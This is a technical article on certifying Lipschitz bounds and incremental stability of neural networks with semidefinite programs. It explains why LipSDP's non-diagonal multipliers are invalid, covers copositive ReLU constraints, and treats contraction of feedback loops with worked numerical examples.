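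The valid bounds are the tightest that the slope restriction alone can give. If ReLU replaces tanh and the weights and biases stay the same, the network's output is 1.5 for x ≤ −1, falls with slope −1 between −1 and 1, and is −0.5 for x ≥ 1. This network reaches both ends of the output range and has Lipschitz constant 1. Any proof that uses only the slope interval [0, 1] also applies to it, so such a proof can't give a tighter output range or a smaller Lipschitz bound.

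### Why the tests did not reveal the error

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues presented LipSDP at NeurIPS 2019, where one reviewer called the claims "theoretically justified". The experiments also seemed to support the claims. The bounds from LipSDP-Network almost matched the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the paper treated as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

That comparison could not have exposed the error. The norm of the product is the Lipschitz constant of the same network with identity activations. For the identity, Δw = Δv, so every coupling term is zero and Lemma 1 holds. For activations with slopes in [0, 1], LipSDP-Network therefore never returns less than this norm, even when its bound is too small for the actual network. In the tanh network above, the product of the weight matrices is (−1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = 0, which equals the false bound.

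The norm of the product of the weight matrices can also exceed the true Lipschitz constant. The earlier ReLU network φ(x) − φ(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

Adding coupling weights gives the solver more choices, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. A reader who assumes all three versions are valid will take the lowest number as the most accurate. Comparing the results with a true lower bound reveals the problem. For the tanh network, the derivative at a single point near x = 1.06 is enough to show it, and Splittgerber's exact constants showed the same problem for larger ReLU networks.

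A bound from LipSDP-Network can still be correct. If the solver sets all the coupling weights to zero, the proof is the same as for LipSDP-Neuron. But if the LipSDP-Network bound is smaller than the LipSDP-Neuron bound, it is unproven.

### What became of LipSDP

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because both use diagonal multipliers. They are also the versions that can handle large networks. In the LipSDP paper's largest test, with 50,000 hidden neurons, the Neuron version took about 12 minutes and the Layer version about 4. The network was split into blocks of five layers and the blocks' bounds were multiplied, which gives a valid bound for the whole network.

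Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem for diagonal T and used it in training. They hold T fixed, which makes the matrix inequality linear in the network's weights after a rearrangement, and they alternate between fitting the data and lowering the Lipschitz bound. They tested the method on MNIST digits with a hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons:

| Training method | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
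|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Penalty on the squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Penalty on the Lipschitz bound | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

Training with a Lipschitz penalty lowered the network's Lipschitz bound by a factor of 11 and kept nearly all of the accuracy, but it took about 45 times as long.

Later work by the LipSDP group mentions the correction in a footnote. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the LipSDP paper, presents a faster way to solve LipSDP. Its version couples neurons i and j only if their positions in the list of neurons differ by at most τ. The large matrix inequality then splits into smaller ones, each covering two successive layers and up to τ further neurons, without changing the optimal value.

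In the footnote, they accept the counterexample and add that the LipSDP claim has "since [been] amended". They also state that, in general, only τ = 0, the diagonal case, certifies the Lipschitz constant. The decomposition is unaffected, since it concerns the pattern of zeros in the matrix. But Xue and colleagues had also presented larger values of τ as a way to tighten the bound with little extra computation. Their experiments used random networks of 5 to 50 layers with τ from 0 to 6, and the tighter bounds for τ above 0 are not guaranteed to be valid.

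Semidefinite programming remains a leading method for Lipschitz bounds, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. Recent work generally uses diagonal multipliers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the LipSDP theorem with a diagonal T and explains that this choice avoids the counterexamples. Xu and Sivaranjani use one multiplier per layer, and Gokhale and colleagues build their incremental constraints from diagonal matrices with positive entries. *LipKernel* calls the non-diagonal construction in LipSDP incorrect and also uses diagonal weights.

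A diagonal multiplier still lets a proof take account of how neurons interact through the weights. *LipKernel* does this one layer at a time, measuring changes before and after each layer with symmetric matrices X₋ and X. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the condition for slopes in [0, 1] is that the matrix with rows (X₋, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − X) is positive semidefinite. It follows that

ΔwᵀXΔw ≤ ΔxᵀX₋Δx,

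where Δx is now the change in the layer's input. Here Λ is diagonal but X need not be. For the tanh network, take X₋ = 1, Λ = I and X with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is a limiting case, because X is only semidefinite and *LipKernel* asks for a positive definite matrix. The left-hand side is then (Δw₂ − Δw₁)² = Δf², the matrix to check is a 3 × 3 matrix of ones, and the bound is again L = 1.

The original lemma still appears in reference works. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents LipSDP with multipliers from a set Tₙ and cites Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper, whose original version includes the invalid couplings in Tₙ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* also states the program with multipliers from Tₙ. Anyone implementing the method from these descriptions needs to restrict Tₙ to diagonal matrices.

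Some activations couple their components by design, and such a coupling can also hold for the differences between two runs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli et al.) treats several such functions, including GroupSort, which sorts the entries within each group of neurons. Sorting preserves the sum, so Σwᵢ = Σvᵢ within each group in every run. Subtracting the equations for two runs gives ΣΔwᵢ = ΣΔvᵢ. Subtraction preserves any linear equation, but not the quadratic inequality for two neurons with the same φ.

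## What ReLU obeys at one input and at two

At a single input, ReLU satisfies quadratic constraints that tanh and other activations with slopes in [0, 1] violate, and these constraints determine ReLU completely. But when two inputs are compared, every quadratic constraint on the differences Δv and Δw that holds for ReLU also holds for every other activation with slopes in [0, 1].

### Three facts and what remains of them

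As noted earlier, three conditions determine the output of a ReLU:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(v − w) = 0.

The equation allows only w = 0 or w = v, and the two inequalities make w the larger of the two. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) uses these conditions to study the stability of networks with feedback, and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) uses them to verify classifiers.

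Now compare the inputs 1 and −1. The outputs are 1 and 0, so Δv = 2 and Δw = 1.

| Fact at one input | Differences for the inputs 1 and −1 | What holds for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| w ≥ 0 | Δw = 1, but −1 if the inputs change places | Δw can have either sign |
| w ≥ v | Δw = 1 is less than Δv = 2 | Δw can be above or below Δv |
| w(v − w) = 0 | Δw(Δv − Δw) = 1 | Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 |

When two inputs are compared, neither sign fact holds in general, and the equation weakens to the slope restriction. A proof can give the equation's term a positive or negative weight because the term is always zero. The slope restriction only guarantees a non-negative term, so its weight must be non-negative.

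The function f(x) = 2φ(x) − x, which equals |x|, shows what goes wrong otherwise. With w = φ(x),

f(x)² − x² = −4w(x − w) = 0,

so |f(x)| = |x|, which is true. For differences, the same algebra gives

Δf² − Δx² = −4Δw(Δx − Δw).

The slope restriction makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so |Δf| ≤ |Δx|. The right-hand side is not always zero, since f(1) and f(−1) are both 1. A proof that treated it as zero would wrongly conclude that |Δf| ≥ |Δx| as well, and hence that different inputs always have different outputs.

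The slope restriction is the tightest possible constraint on a single ReLU's differences, because ReLU produces every pair (Δv, Δw) that the restriction allows. If Δv is positive and Δw lies between 0 and Δv, the inputs v₁ = Δw and v₂ = Δw − Δv have outputs Δw and 0, so the inputs differ by Δv and the outputs by Δw. If Δv is negative, the same construction works with the inputs exchanged.

With n ReLUs, one can choose the two inputs of each neuron separately, so the possible differences are all those in which each Δwᵢ lies between 0 and its own Δvᵢ. A quadratic constraint on the differences is valid for ReLU exactly when it holds on this whole set, and then it also holds for tanh, or for a mixture of activations with slopes in [0, 1]. So no such constraint can depend on all the neurons being ReLUs, whereas the invalid coupling in LipSDP depended on the neurons sharing an activation function.

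### The complete set at one input

Vahedi Noori and colleagues asked which quadratic constraints n ReLUs satisfy at one input. Each constraint has the form zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every v, where z = (v, w) contains the ReLUs' inputs v and outputs w, and M is a symmetric 2n × 2n matrix.

ReLU is linear once the signs of its inputs are known. Let p be the vector of absolute values of the inputs, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the sign of each input, 1 or −1, on its diagonal. Then

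v = Dp and w = ½(I + D)p,

because ½(1 + Dᵢᵢ) is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Substituting both into zᵀMz gives a quadratic form in p alone, pᵀM_D p, where

M_D = EᵀME and E stacks D on top of ½(I + D).

For a fixed D, p can be any vector without negative entries, so the constraint requires pᵀM_D p ≥ 0 for all such p. A matrix with this property is called copositive. The signs in D can be chosen in 2ⁿ ways, so M gives a valid constraint if and only if all 2ⁿ matrices M_D are copositive.

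With one ReLU, the two conditions are just two numbers. The inequality

av² + 2bvw + cw² ≥ 0

holds for every negative input if a ≥ 0, and for every positive input if a + 2b + c ≥ 0. For w(v − w), both numbers are zero, and this is why its weight can have either sign.

Copositivity is a weaker condition than positive semidefiniteness. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives the form 2p₁p₂, which is non-negative when p₁ and p₂ are, but negative at (1, −1). A proof can use matrices like this one to multiply sign constraints together. Neither w nor r = w − v has a negative entry, so products such as w₁w₂, r₁r₂ and w₁r₂ are non-negative. More generally, any copositive matrix Q gives a valid constraint on the vector (r, w). Ebihara and colleagues use (1, r, w) instead, which also brings in the linear inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v.

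The coupling constraint between two ReLUs at one input follows from such products. Since wᵢrᵢ = 0 for each neuron,

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(rⱼ − rᵢ) = wᵢrⱼ + wⱼrᵢ ≥ 0.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved that no static coupling based on slopes adds anything to a proof that already includes the copositive products and the equation w(v − w) = 0 for each neuron. The complete set contains further constraints, which tightened the bounds for a small feedback system.

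A quadratic form without linear terms has the same value at z and −z, so every constraint in the complete set also holds for the flipped ReLU, min(0, v). The paper states that no third function satisfies the whole set, but this requires two assumptions that the theorem omits. There must be at least two neurons, because the identity function satisfies both conditions for a single neuron. Each output must also depend only on its own input. Otherwise a function could act as ReLU on some input vectors and as flipped ReLU on others, and no constraint that involves only one input vector at a time would exclude it. A proof that uses (v, w, 1) can rule out the flipped ReLU by adding w ≥ 0.

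### Two inputs as twice as many neurons

A constraint on differences involves two input vectors, v and v′, each with n entries. Stacked on top of each other, they form one input vector for 2n ReLUs, whose outputs are w and w′. Let R be the matrix that computes the differences, so that

(Δv, Δw) = R(v, v′, w, w′).

The quadratic form in the differences is then a quadratic form in the stacked vector, with RᵀMR in place of M. So M gives an incremental constraint for n ReLUs exactly when RᵀMR gives a pointwise constraint for 2n ReLUs. This is self-composition applied to the activation layer. The earlier test now covers 2²ⁿ = 4ⁿ sign patterns, each with a matrix of 2n rows.

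For n = 1, the two runs of one neuron take the place of neurons i and j in the coupling identity above:

Δw(Δv − Δw) = wr′ + w′r.

In each run the product wr is zero, but the right-hand side combines values from different runs. At the inputs 1 and −1, w = 1 and r′ = 1, while w′ and r are zero, so the sum is 1.

Most of the 4ⁿ conditions are redundant. When a neuron's two inputs have opposite signs, its output difference can already take any value between 0 and Δv, as the construction with v₁ and v₂ showed. So only the 2ⁿ patterns in which v and v′ have opposite signs at every neuron need testing. Exchanging v and v′ reverses the signs of all the differences without changing the quadratic form, so half of these patterns are enough. Three ReLUs then need 4 conditions instead of 64.

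### The cost of copositivity

Ten ReLUs need 1,024 conditions at one input and, in the published form, 1,048,576 for pairs of inputs. Removing the redundant conditions reduces the second number to 512, but that count still doubles with each added neuron.

Each condition is also hard to check. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is a co-NP-complete problem, as *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) notes, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all matrices. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead look for a decomposition

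M_D = S + N,

where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Both parts are non-negative on vectors without negative entries, so M_D is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for S and N.

Every copositive matrix with at most four rows has such a decomposition, but some with five or more do not. Requiring the decomposition therefore yields only valid constraints but may miss some. For pairs of inputs to n ReLUs, the matrices have 2n rows, so the method is guaranteed to find every constraint only when n is one or two. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* uses a simpler and smaller set, in which the matrix Q for the products has no negative entries.

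### A valid link between two neurons

While studying the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a new incremental constraint on two neurons:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

The proof has two cases. If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, or one of them is zero, then Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0 because each Δwᵢ has the sign of Δvᵢ or is zero. The left-hand side is then a sum of non-negative terms.

If the signs are opposite, Δw₁Δw₂ is zero or negative. Each Δwᵢ is at most as large in size as Δvᵢ, so Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ Δv₁Δv₂, and therefore

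(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δv₁Δv₂ = Δv₁² + Δv₂² ≥ 0.

The argument requires only that slopes lie in [0, 1], so the constraint also covers tanh and the sigmoid. We can strengthen the constraint by replacing the 2 with a 4, since the last expression in the second case then becomes (Δv₁ + Δv₂)².

A diagonal multiplier cannot reproduce this constraint, although it follows from the two slope restrictions. The S-procedure requires subtracting λ₁Δw₁(Δv₁ − Δw₁) and λ₂Δw₂(Δv₂ − Δw₂) from the left-hand side. If Δv₁ = Δv₂ = t, the result is linear in t and unbounded below unless λ₁ and λ₂ are both zero. In that case only 2Δw₁Δw₂ is left, which is negative when Δw₁ and Δw₂ have opposite signs. The S-procedure therefore fails here, as it did for x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

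Links between neurons are therefore possible for pairs of inputs, but each needs its own proof.

### A small network with an exact bound

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the constraints on a network with three inputs, a layer of two ReLUs, a layer of one ReLU, and two outputs. They used the LipSDP condition with different sets of multipliers:

| Constraints on differences | Lipschitz bound | Time |
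|---|---|---|
| Diagonal multiplier | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal multiplier and the new family | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, with the S + N condition | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The new family, weighted sums of the constraint above over pairs of neurons, gave no improvement here. The complete set lowered the bound by about 6%. Among 10⁷ random pairs of inputs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 1.1817, the same as the upper bound. Any such ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the upper bound is exact to four decimal places.

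The network is small enough to confirm this by hand. If the last ReLU is off, the output is constant. If it is on, the derivative has norm 1.1804 when only the first neuron of the first layer is on, 1.1815 when only the second is on, and 1.1817 when both are. So no choice of biases can give a Lipschitz constant above 1.1817.

A diagonal multiplier also does badly on a simpler network with three equal slopes. Let

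w₁ = φ(x + b₁), w₂ = φ(x + b₂) and f(x) = (w₁ − ½w₂, (√3/2)w₂).

With ReLU activations, the derivative has norm 1 whether one neuron is on or both are. The squared change in the output is

‖Δf‖² = Δw₁² − Δw₁Δw₂ + Δw₂².

The best diagonal multiplier gives the bound √(9/8), or about 1.061, which is again 6% too high.

Here a link between the neurons closes the gap. The function v − φ(v) also has slopes in [0, 1], so the new constraint remains valid with Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ in place of Δwᵢ. In this network Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δx, so the square vanishes and the constraint becomes (Δx − Δw₁)(Δx − Δw₂) ≥ 0. Now

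Δx² − ‖Δf‖² = (Δx − Δw₁)(Δx − Δw₂) + Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) + Δw₂(Δx − Δw₂).

All three products are non-negative, which proves the exact bound |Δx| ≥ ‖Δf‖.

### Activations that act on groups of neurons

MaxMin, which returns the larger and the smaller of two values, and its generalisation GroupSort need their own incremental constraints, because each output depends on several values and the slope restriction for single neurons does not apply. If MaxMin is rewritten with ReLUs, a diagonal multiplier gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant is 1. Pauli and six co-authors instead combined the inequality ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δv‖ for each group with the earlier equation ΣΔwᵢ = ΣΔvᵢ. For a MaxMin network with eight layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST, their bound was 722, compared with 1,684 from the ReLU version and 1,241 from the product of the weight norms. Sampled derivatives showed that the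 true constant was at least 258. The complete set of constraints at a single network input is also much simpler for one MaxMin pair than for ReLU. Vahedi Noori and colleagues showed that it requires only two matrices to be positive semidefinite, one for each order of the values. Changing the sign of both values reverses their order but leaves the quadratic form unchanged, so each matrix's quadratic form must be non-negative for all vectors, and no copositivity condition is needed.

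### Larger networks

Recent methods for larger networks use only part of the complete sets. Khalife and colleagues, who bound output ranges, call the complete set at one input "computationally prohibitive" for all hidden neurons together. They divide the undecided ReLUs into blocks of limited size and apply the copositive products within each block, using the S + N condition. A block can contain neurons from different layers, or neurons from one layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. They add these products only when computing the final output range, because bounding the hidden layers already takes a separate semidefinite program for every direction, and the products would slow each program for little gain.

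In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) also avoid copositive matrices, leaving those constraints to future work. They use matrices whose entries have prescribed signs, which are easy to check.

For pairs of inputs, even diagonal multipliers require a lot of computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP with such multipliers as far less scalable than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) also uses diagonal multipliers, although three of its authors helped derive the complete set of multipliers. The size of the matrices in its feedback conditions depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth.

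Constraints on small blocks of neurons would also be valid for pairs of inputs, since a constraint on the differences of a few neurons still holds when they belong to a larger network. For a block of four ReLUs, the published form has 256 copositivity conditions, and removing the redundant ones leaves 8.

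## Stability of one equilibrium and stability of every trajectory

Proofs about feedback loops, where the activations' outputs influence their later inputs, use the same constraints as before. To prove that trajectories approach one equilibrium, they use constraints on values. Proving that any two trajectories approach each other involves constraints on differences.

### Lurye systems

A Lurye system (also spelled Lur'e) is a linear system in feedback with a nonlinear function. In discrete time it has the form

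x⁺ = Ax + Bw + d, v = Cx + b, w = φ(v),

where x is the state, x⁺ is the state one step later and d is an external input.

A recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back as input, has this form, and so does a machine whose controller is a neural network. Yin and colleagues collect the activations of all the controller's layers in one vector w, which leaves everything else in the loop linear. With several layers, v also depends on w through a term Dw, so the equation for v must have a unique solution at every step. A feed-forward controller guarantees this because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

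The table lists five properties of such a loop. The size ‖x‖ of a signal x is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time steps.

| Property | Trajectories compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Global stability of an equilibrium x* | any trajectory with x*, under the same constant input | x stays near x* if it starts near, and always converges to x* |
| Finite gain γ | a trajectory from x(0) = 0 with zero | ‖x‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ |
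| Incremental gain γ | two trajectories from the same initial state | ‖Δx‖ ≤ γ‖Δd‖ |
| Incremental stability | any two under the same input | Δx stays small if it starts small, and tends to zero |
| Contraction with factor ρ < 1 | any two under the same input | in a fixed norm, Δx shrinks at least by the factor ρ at every step |

Contraction implies incremental stability and guarantees a unique, globally stable equilibrium for every constant input. Krebbekx, Tóth and Das (2025) note in *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* that a finite incremental gain implies a finite gain if zero input produces zero output. The two gains are equal for linear systems, but Miller (2025) warns in *Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Luré Systems* that a nonlinear loop may have a finite gain but no finite incremental gain.

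George Zames, who founded much of this theory in the 1960s, defined stability in the stronger sense. *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (Chen, Khong and Sepulchre, 2025) explains that he did so because a system is of little practical use if a tiny change in its input can drastically change its output.

### A loop with a sector bound and no slope bound

Consider the loop with a single state

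x⁺ = 0.9 x sin x + d.

The function x sin x lies in the sector [−1, 1] because |sin x| ≤ 1. When d = 0, this gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x|, so every trajectory shrinks to zero. With an input and x(0) = 0, the same bound gives ‖x‖ ≤ 0.9‖x‖ + ‖d‖, so the gain is at most 10. No smaller bound holds, because an input of π/2 at the first step brings the state to π/2, and an input of π/20 at every later step keeps it there, at ten times the size of the input.

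Now hold d at 0.2. The loop has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Slope of 0.9 x sin x there | Nearby trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.46 | approach |
| 1.17 | 1.24 | move away |
| 1.75 | 0.61 | approach |

A trajectory that starts at 1.1 goes to 0.26, and one that starts at 1.2 goes to 1.75. The distance between them grows from 0.1 to 1.49 even though they receive the same input. Both can also start from zero if their inputs are 1.1 and 1.2 at the first step and 0.2 afterwards. The total input difference is then 0.1, but the output difference lasts as long as the input stays at 0.2. So the loop has no finite incremental gain, although its gain is 10.

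With d = 1.15, a state that starts from zero ends up alternating between about 2.02 and 2.79. An incrementally stable system cannot do this. Krebbekx, Tóth and Das show that its output eventually has the same period as its input, so a constant input must produce a constant output in the long run.

With d = 0, any two trajectories converge because both go to zero, but the distance between them can grow along the way. For example, the states 2π and 2.5π are 1.57 apart, and one step later they are at 0 and 7.07.

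Replacing x sin x with a function whose slopes lie in [−1, 1], such as sin x, prevents all of this. Any two trajectories under the same input then satisfy |Δx⁺| ≤ 0.9|Δx|, and the incremental gain is at most 10. With d = 0.2, every trajectory of x⁺ = 0.9 sin x + d converges to about 0.91.

### When one certificate proves both properties

The two proofs for this loop use the same algebra. In general, one looks for a positive definite matrix P, a diagonal multiplier Λ with non-negative entries and a factor ρ < 1 such that

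(Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) − ρ²xᵀPx + 2(w − αCx)ᵀΛ(βCx − w) ≤ 0

for all vectors x and w. For fixed ρ a semidefinite program can search for P and Λ.

Suppose first that x and w are values, with b = 0 and d = 0. If φ lies in the sector [α, β], the last term is non-negative, so V(x) = xᵀPx is multiplied by at most ρ² at every step. Because V decreases along trajectories in this way, it is a Lyapunov function, and zero is globally stable.

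The same argument applies to the difference between two trajectories, with Δx and Δw in place of x and w. The constants b cancel, and so does any input d that both trajectories share, even if it changes over time. If φ has slopes in [α, β], the last term is again non-negative, and V(Δx) falls by the factor ρ². Gokhale and colleagues state this second version as a condition for contraction.

For 0.9 x sin x, with α = −1 and β = 1, choosing P = 1, ρ = 0.9 and Λ = 0.405 makes the left-hand side exactly zero. A solver would return these numbers for both x sin x and sin x, but they prove contraction only for sin x.

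Exchanging the two kinds of constraint is therefore safe if the interval is a valid slope interval, the multiplier is constant and diagonal, and the constraints hold for all inputs. For ReLU and tanh the two intervals coincide, so any proof of global stability that uses only the sector [0, 1] and a diagonal multiplier also proves contraction. A proof of contraction for GELU would have to use the slope interval [−0.129, 1.129] instead of the sector [0, 1]. Gain bounds carry over in the same way. Adding ‖x‖² − γ²‖d‖² to the inequality gives a finite gain if the proof uses the sector constraint, and a finite incremental gain if it uses the slope constraint.

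The classical circle criterion has the same double use. Let W(jω) be the complex number by which the linear part multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω on the way from w to v. For a stable linear part and a single activation with interval [0, k], the criterion requires

Re W(jω) < 1/k for every ω.

*Assessing Linear Control Strategies for Zero-Speed Fin Roll Damping* (Savin, Ambrosovskaya and colleagues, 2025) applies the incremental version to a ship at rest whose fins flap to counteract rolling. Waves disturb the ship constantly, so showing that it converges to an equilibrium without disturbance would reveal little about how it moves at sea. Incremental stability ensures that the ship's long-run motion under a given sequence of waves does not depend on how it started, and that small changes in the waves produce only small changes in the motion.

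The model takes the fins' torque to be proportional to h(ω), where ω now stands for the fins' rate of turn. The function h(ω) equals cω|ω| up to a maximum rate ω_max and is constant beyond it. Its steepest slope is 2cω_max, while the largest ratio h(ω)/ω is cω_max. Savin and colleagues define k as 2cω_max, which is the correct slope limit, but in the same line equate it with the largest torque divided by ω_max, which is the sector limit and half as large. A designer who used the smaller value to set the interval in the criterion would prove that the equilibrium is stable, but not that any two motions converge.

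A correct incremental bound also has to be applied to the right pair of trajectories. Miller uses linear programming to show that, in a population model with five age groups, the largest output difference is at most 5.07 times the largest input difference. The simulated input is a slow cosine of amplitude 0.15 plus noise of at most 0.05. Two such inputs with different noise differ by at most 0.1, so their outputs differ by at most 0.51 after the initial transient. Miller draws a band of ±0.51 around the equilibrium for zero input. The simulated trajectories stayed within this band, but the bound guarantees only about ±1.01 around that equilibrium, because the noisy input can differ from zero by 0.2.

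### Regions of attraction from local sectors

Many loops with neural network controllers are stable only near their equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which the loop converges to it. Yin and colleagues estimate this region with offset sectors that hold on a limited range:

1. Choose a range around the equilibrium for the inputs to the first layer of neurons.
2. Compute the resulting ranges for later layers, and an offset sector for every neuron on its range.
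3. Find P and Λ for which V(x − x*) decreases at every step, and for which every state with V ≤ 1 keeps the first layer within the chosen range.

The set V ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid. A state inside it satisfies the sector constraints, so V decreases and the next state is also inside. By induction, the trajectory stays inside and converges to x*. A wider range in the first step allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several ranges.

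A loop with one neuron shows what such a certificate covers. Let the machine obey x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d, which is unstable on its own, and let the controller be u = −1.5 tanh x. For |x| ≤ r, tanh has the sector [tanh(r)/r, 1], so with d = 0

|x⁺| ≤ 1.5(1 − tanh(r)/r)|x|.

The factor is below 1 for every r up to about 2.98. The loop has another equilibrium at that value of r, so the local sector gives the exact region of attraction.

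The difference between two trajectories can grow, because the slope of the loop at x is 1.5 tanh²x, which exceeds 1 when |x| is above about 1.15. Suppose a constant disturbance d = 0.5 acts on two copies of the loop that start at 1.8 and 1.9, both well inside the region of attraction for d = 0. The first converges to 0.59, and the second grows without limit. A contraction certificate would have to use local slopes and could cover only the states between about −1.15 and 1.15.

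In the main example of Yin and colleagues, a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons balances an inverted pendulum. The pendulum also contributes a nonlinearity, θ − sin θ, where θ is its angle. For angles up to 0.73 radians, this function has the sector [0, 0.087] and the slope interval [0, 0.255]. The paper uses the sector to limit the function's value at a single time, and the slope interval in a constraint between successive times.

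### Couplings and ReLU facts in a loop

The full multiplier T can help to prove stability of an equilibrium, but not incremental stability. Take the two tanh neurons from the counterexample to LipSDP, with inputs −x − 1 and −x + 1, and close the loop:

x⁺ = 2(w₂ − w₁) = 2(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)).

As before, the coupling correctly gives 0 ≤ w₂ − w₁ ≤ 2, so x⁺ lies between 0 and 4. But applying the coupling to differences between trajectories would falsely imply that any two trajectories meet after one step. The loop has a stable oscillation between about 0.07 and 3.04, so two trajectories that start at these values swap places at every step and never meet.

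The facts that hold only for ReLU fail in a similar way. Let φ be the ReLU and consider

x⁺ = 0.8(φ(x + d) − φ(−x + d)).

With d = 0 the two neurons receive x and −x. Their outputs satisfy w₁w₂ ≥ 0, since neither is negative, and each satisfies w² ≤ wv by the sector bound. Hence

(w₁ − w₂)² ≤ w₁² + w₂² ≤ x(w₁ − w₂),

which gives |w₁ − w₂| ≤ |x| and |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x|. This proof is correct, and zero is globally stable.

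The argument fails when every variable is replaced by its difference Δ between two trajectories, because Δw₁Δw₂ can be negative. If it held, the distance between any two trajectories under the same input would shrink by a factor of 0.8 at each step. With d = 1, however, both neurons are on near x = 0, so x⁺ = 1.6x there and trajectories near zero move away from it. Trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 converge to 4 and −4.

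If x(0) = 0, the state stays at zero for every d. The gain and the incremental gain from that initial state are therefore both 0, so we cannot detect this instability from either gain. Incremental stability also covers trajectories with different initial states, and in this example those trajectories move apart.

### A ReLU loop with three limits

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested their complete pointwise set on a loop with four states and four ReLUs. A loop scaling s multiplies the signals the ReLUs feed back. At s = 0 the ReLUs have no effect, and the gain from the external input to the output is 39.8. As s grows, the loop may become unstable.

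The earlier ReLU constraints, which combine the equation w(v − w) = 0 with copositive products, do not prove stability from s = 0.699 onwards. The complete set proves it up to about s = 1.10 and gives smaller gain bounds at scalings where both sets work. Computation times were similar, at 22.1 seconds for 20 values of s with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the earlier constraints.

These proofs rely on the signs of the ReLUs' outputs, so they concern only convergence to zero and the gain measured from zero. The published matrices group four steps of a smaller loop into one, so the four ReLUs are one ReLU at four successive times. This allows a rough comparison with an incremental proof. In the smaller loop, the real part of the linear response from w to v reaches about 5.04, so the circle criterion for the slope interval [0, s] holds for s up to about 1/5.04.

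| Constraints | Proof up to s of about | Property proved |
|---|---|---|
| Slope restriction with diagonal multiplier | 0.198 | any two trajectories converge |
| Earlier ReLU set | 0.70 | zero is stable, finite gain |
| Complete pointwise set | 1.10 | zero is stable, finite gain |

Between 0.198 and 1.10, the loop may or may not be incrementally stable. The complete incremental set might raise the limit of 0.198, but the pointwise set cannot, however tightly it describes the ReLU.

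### Contraction of recurrent networks

Gokhale and colleagues derive contraction conditions for two standard models of recurrent networks in continuous time,

ẋ = −x + φ(Wx + u) and ẋ = −x + Wφ(x) + u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x and u is the input. The first is the firing-rate model and the second the Hopfield model. A weight matrix W satisfies the condition for one model exactly when its transpose satisfies the condition for the other. The discrete-time versions omit the term −x and set x⁺ equal to the rest. Their conditions are stricter, so every W that passes in discrete time also passes in continuous time.

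For a symmetric W and slopes in [0, 1], the continuous-time condition holds whenever the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1. No stability condition that covers all these activations could allow a larger eigenvalue, because the identity is one of them, and with the identity the system is linear and unstable if an eigenvalue of W exceeds 1.

Matrices that are not symmetric can separate the two notions of stability. Gokhale and colleagues consider the W with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), for which a classical test for stability of an equilibrium succeeds but no fixed norm of the form √(xᵀPx) gives contraction. The Hopfield model with ReLU shows why. With u = 0 and w = φ(x), the squared length of w changes at the rate

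d/dt ‖w‖² = 2wᵀẋ = −2wᵀx + 2wᵀWw = −2‖w‖².

The last step uses the ReLU equation wᵢxᵢ = wᵢ² and the fact that wᵀWw = 0 for this W. So w decays to zero exponentially, x also converges to zero, and the equilibrium at zero is globally stable.

Only the neurons that are on transmit a small difference between two trajectories. If only neuron 2 is on, Δx₂ drives Δx₁ with weight 4, and contraction requires p₂₂ > 4p₁₁, where p₁₁ and p₂₂ are the diagonal entries of P. If only neuron 1 is on, the roles are reversed and contraction requires p₁₁ > 4p₂₂, so no P satisfies both conditions.

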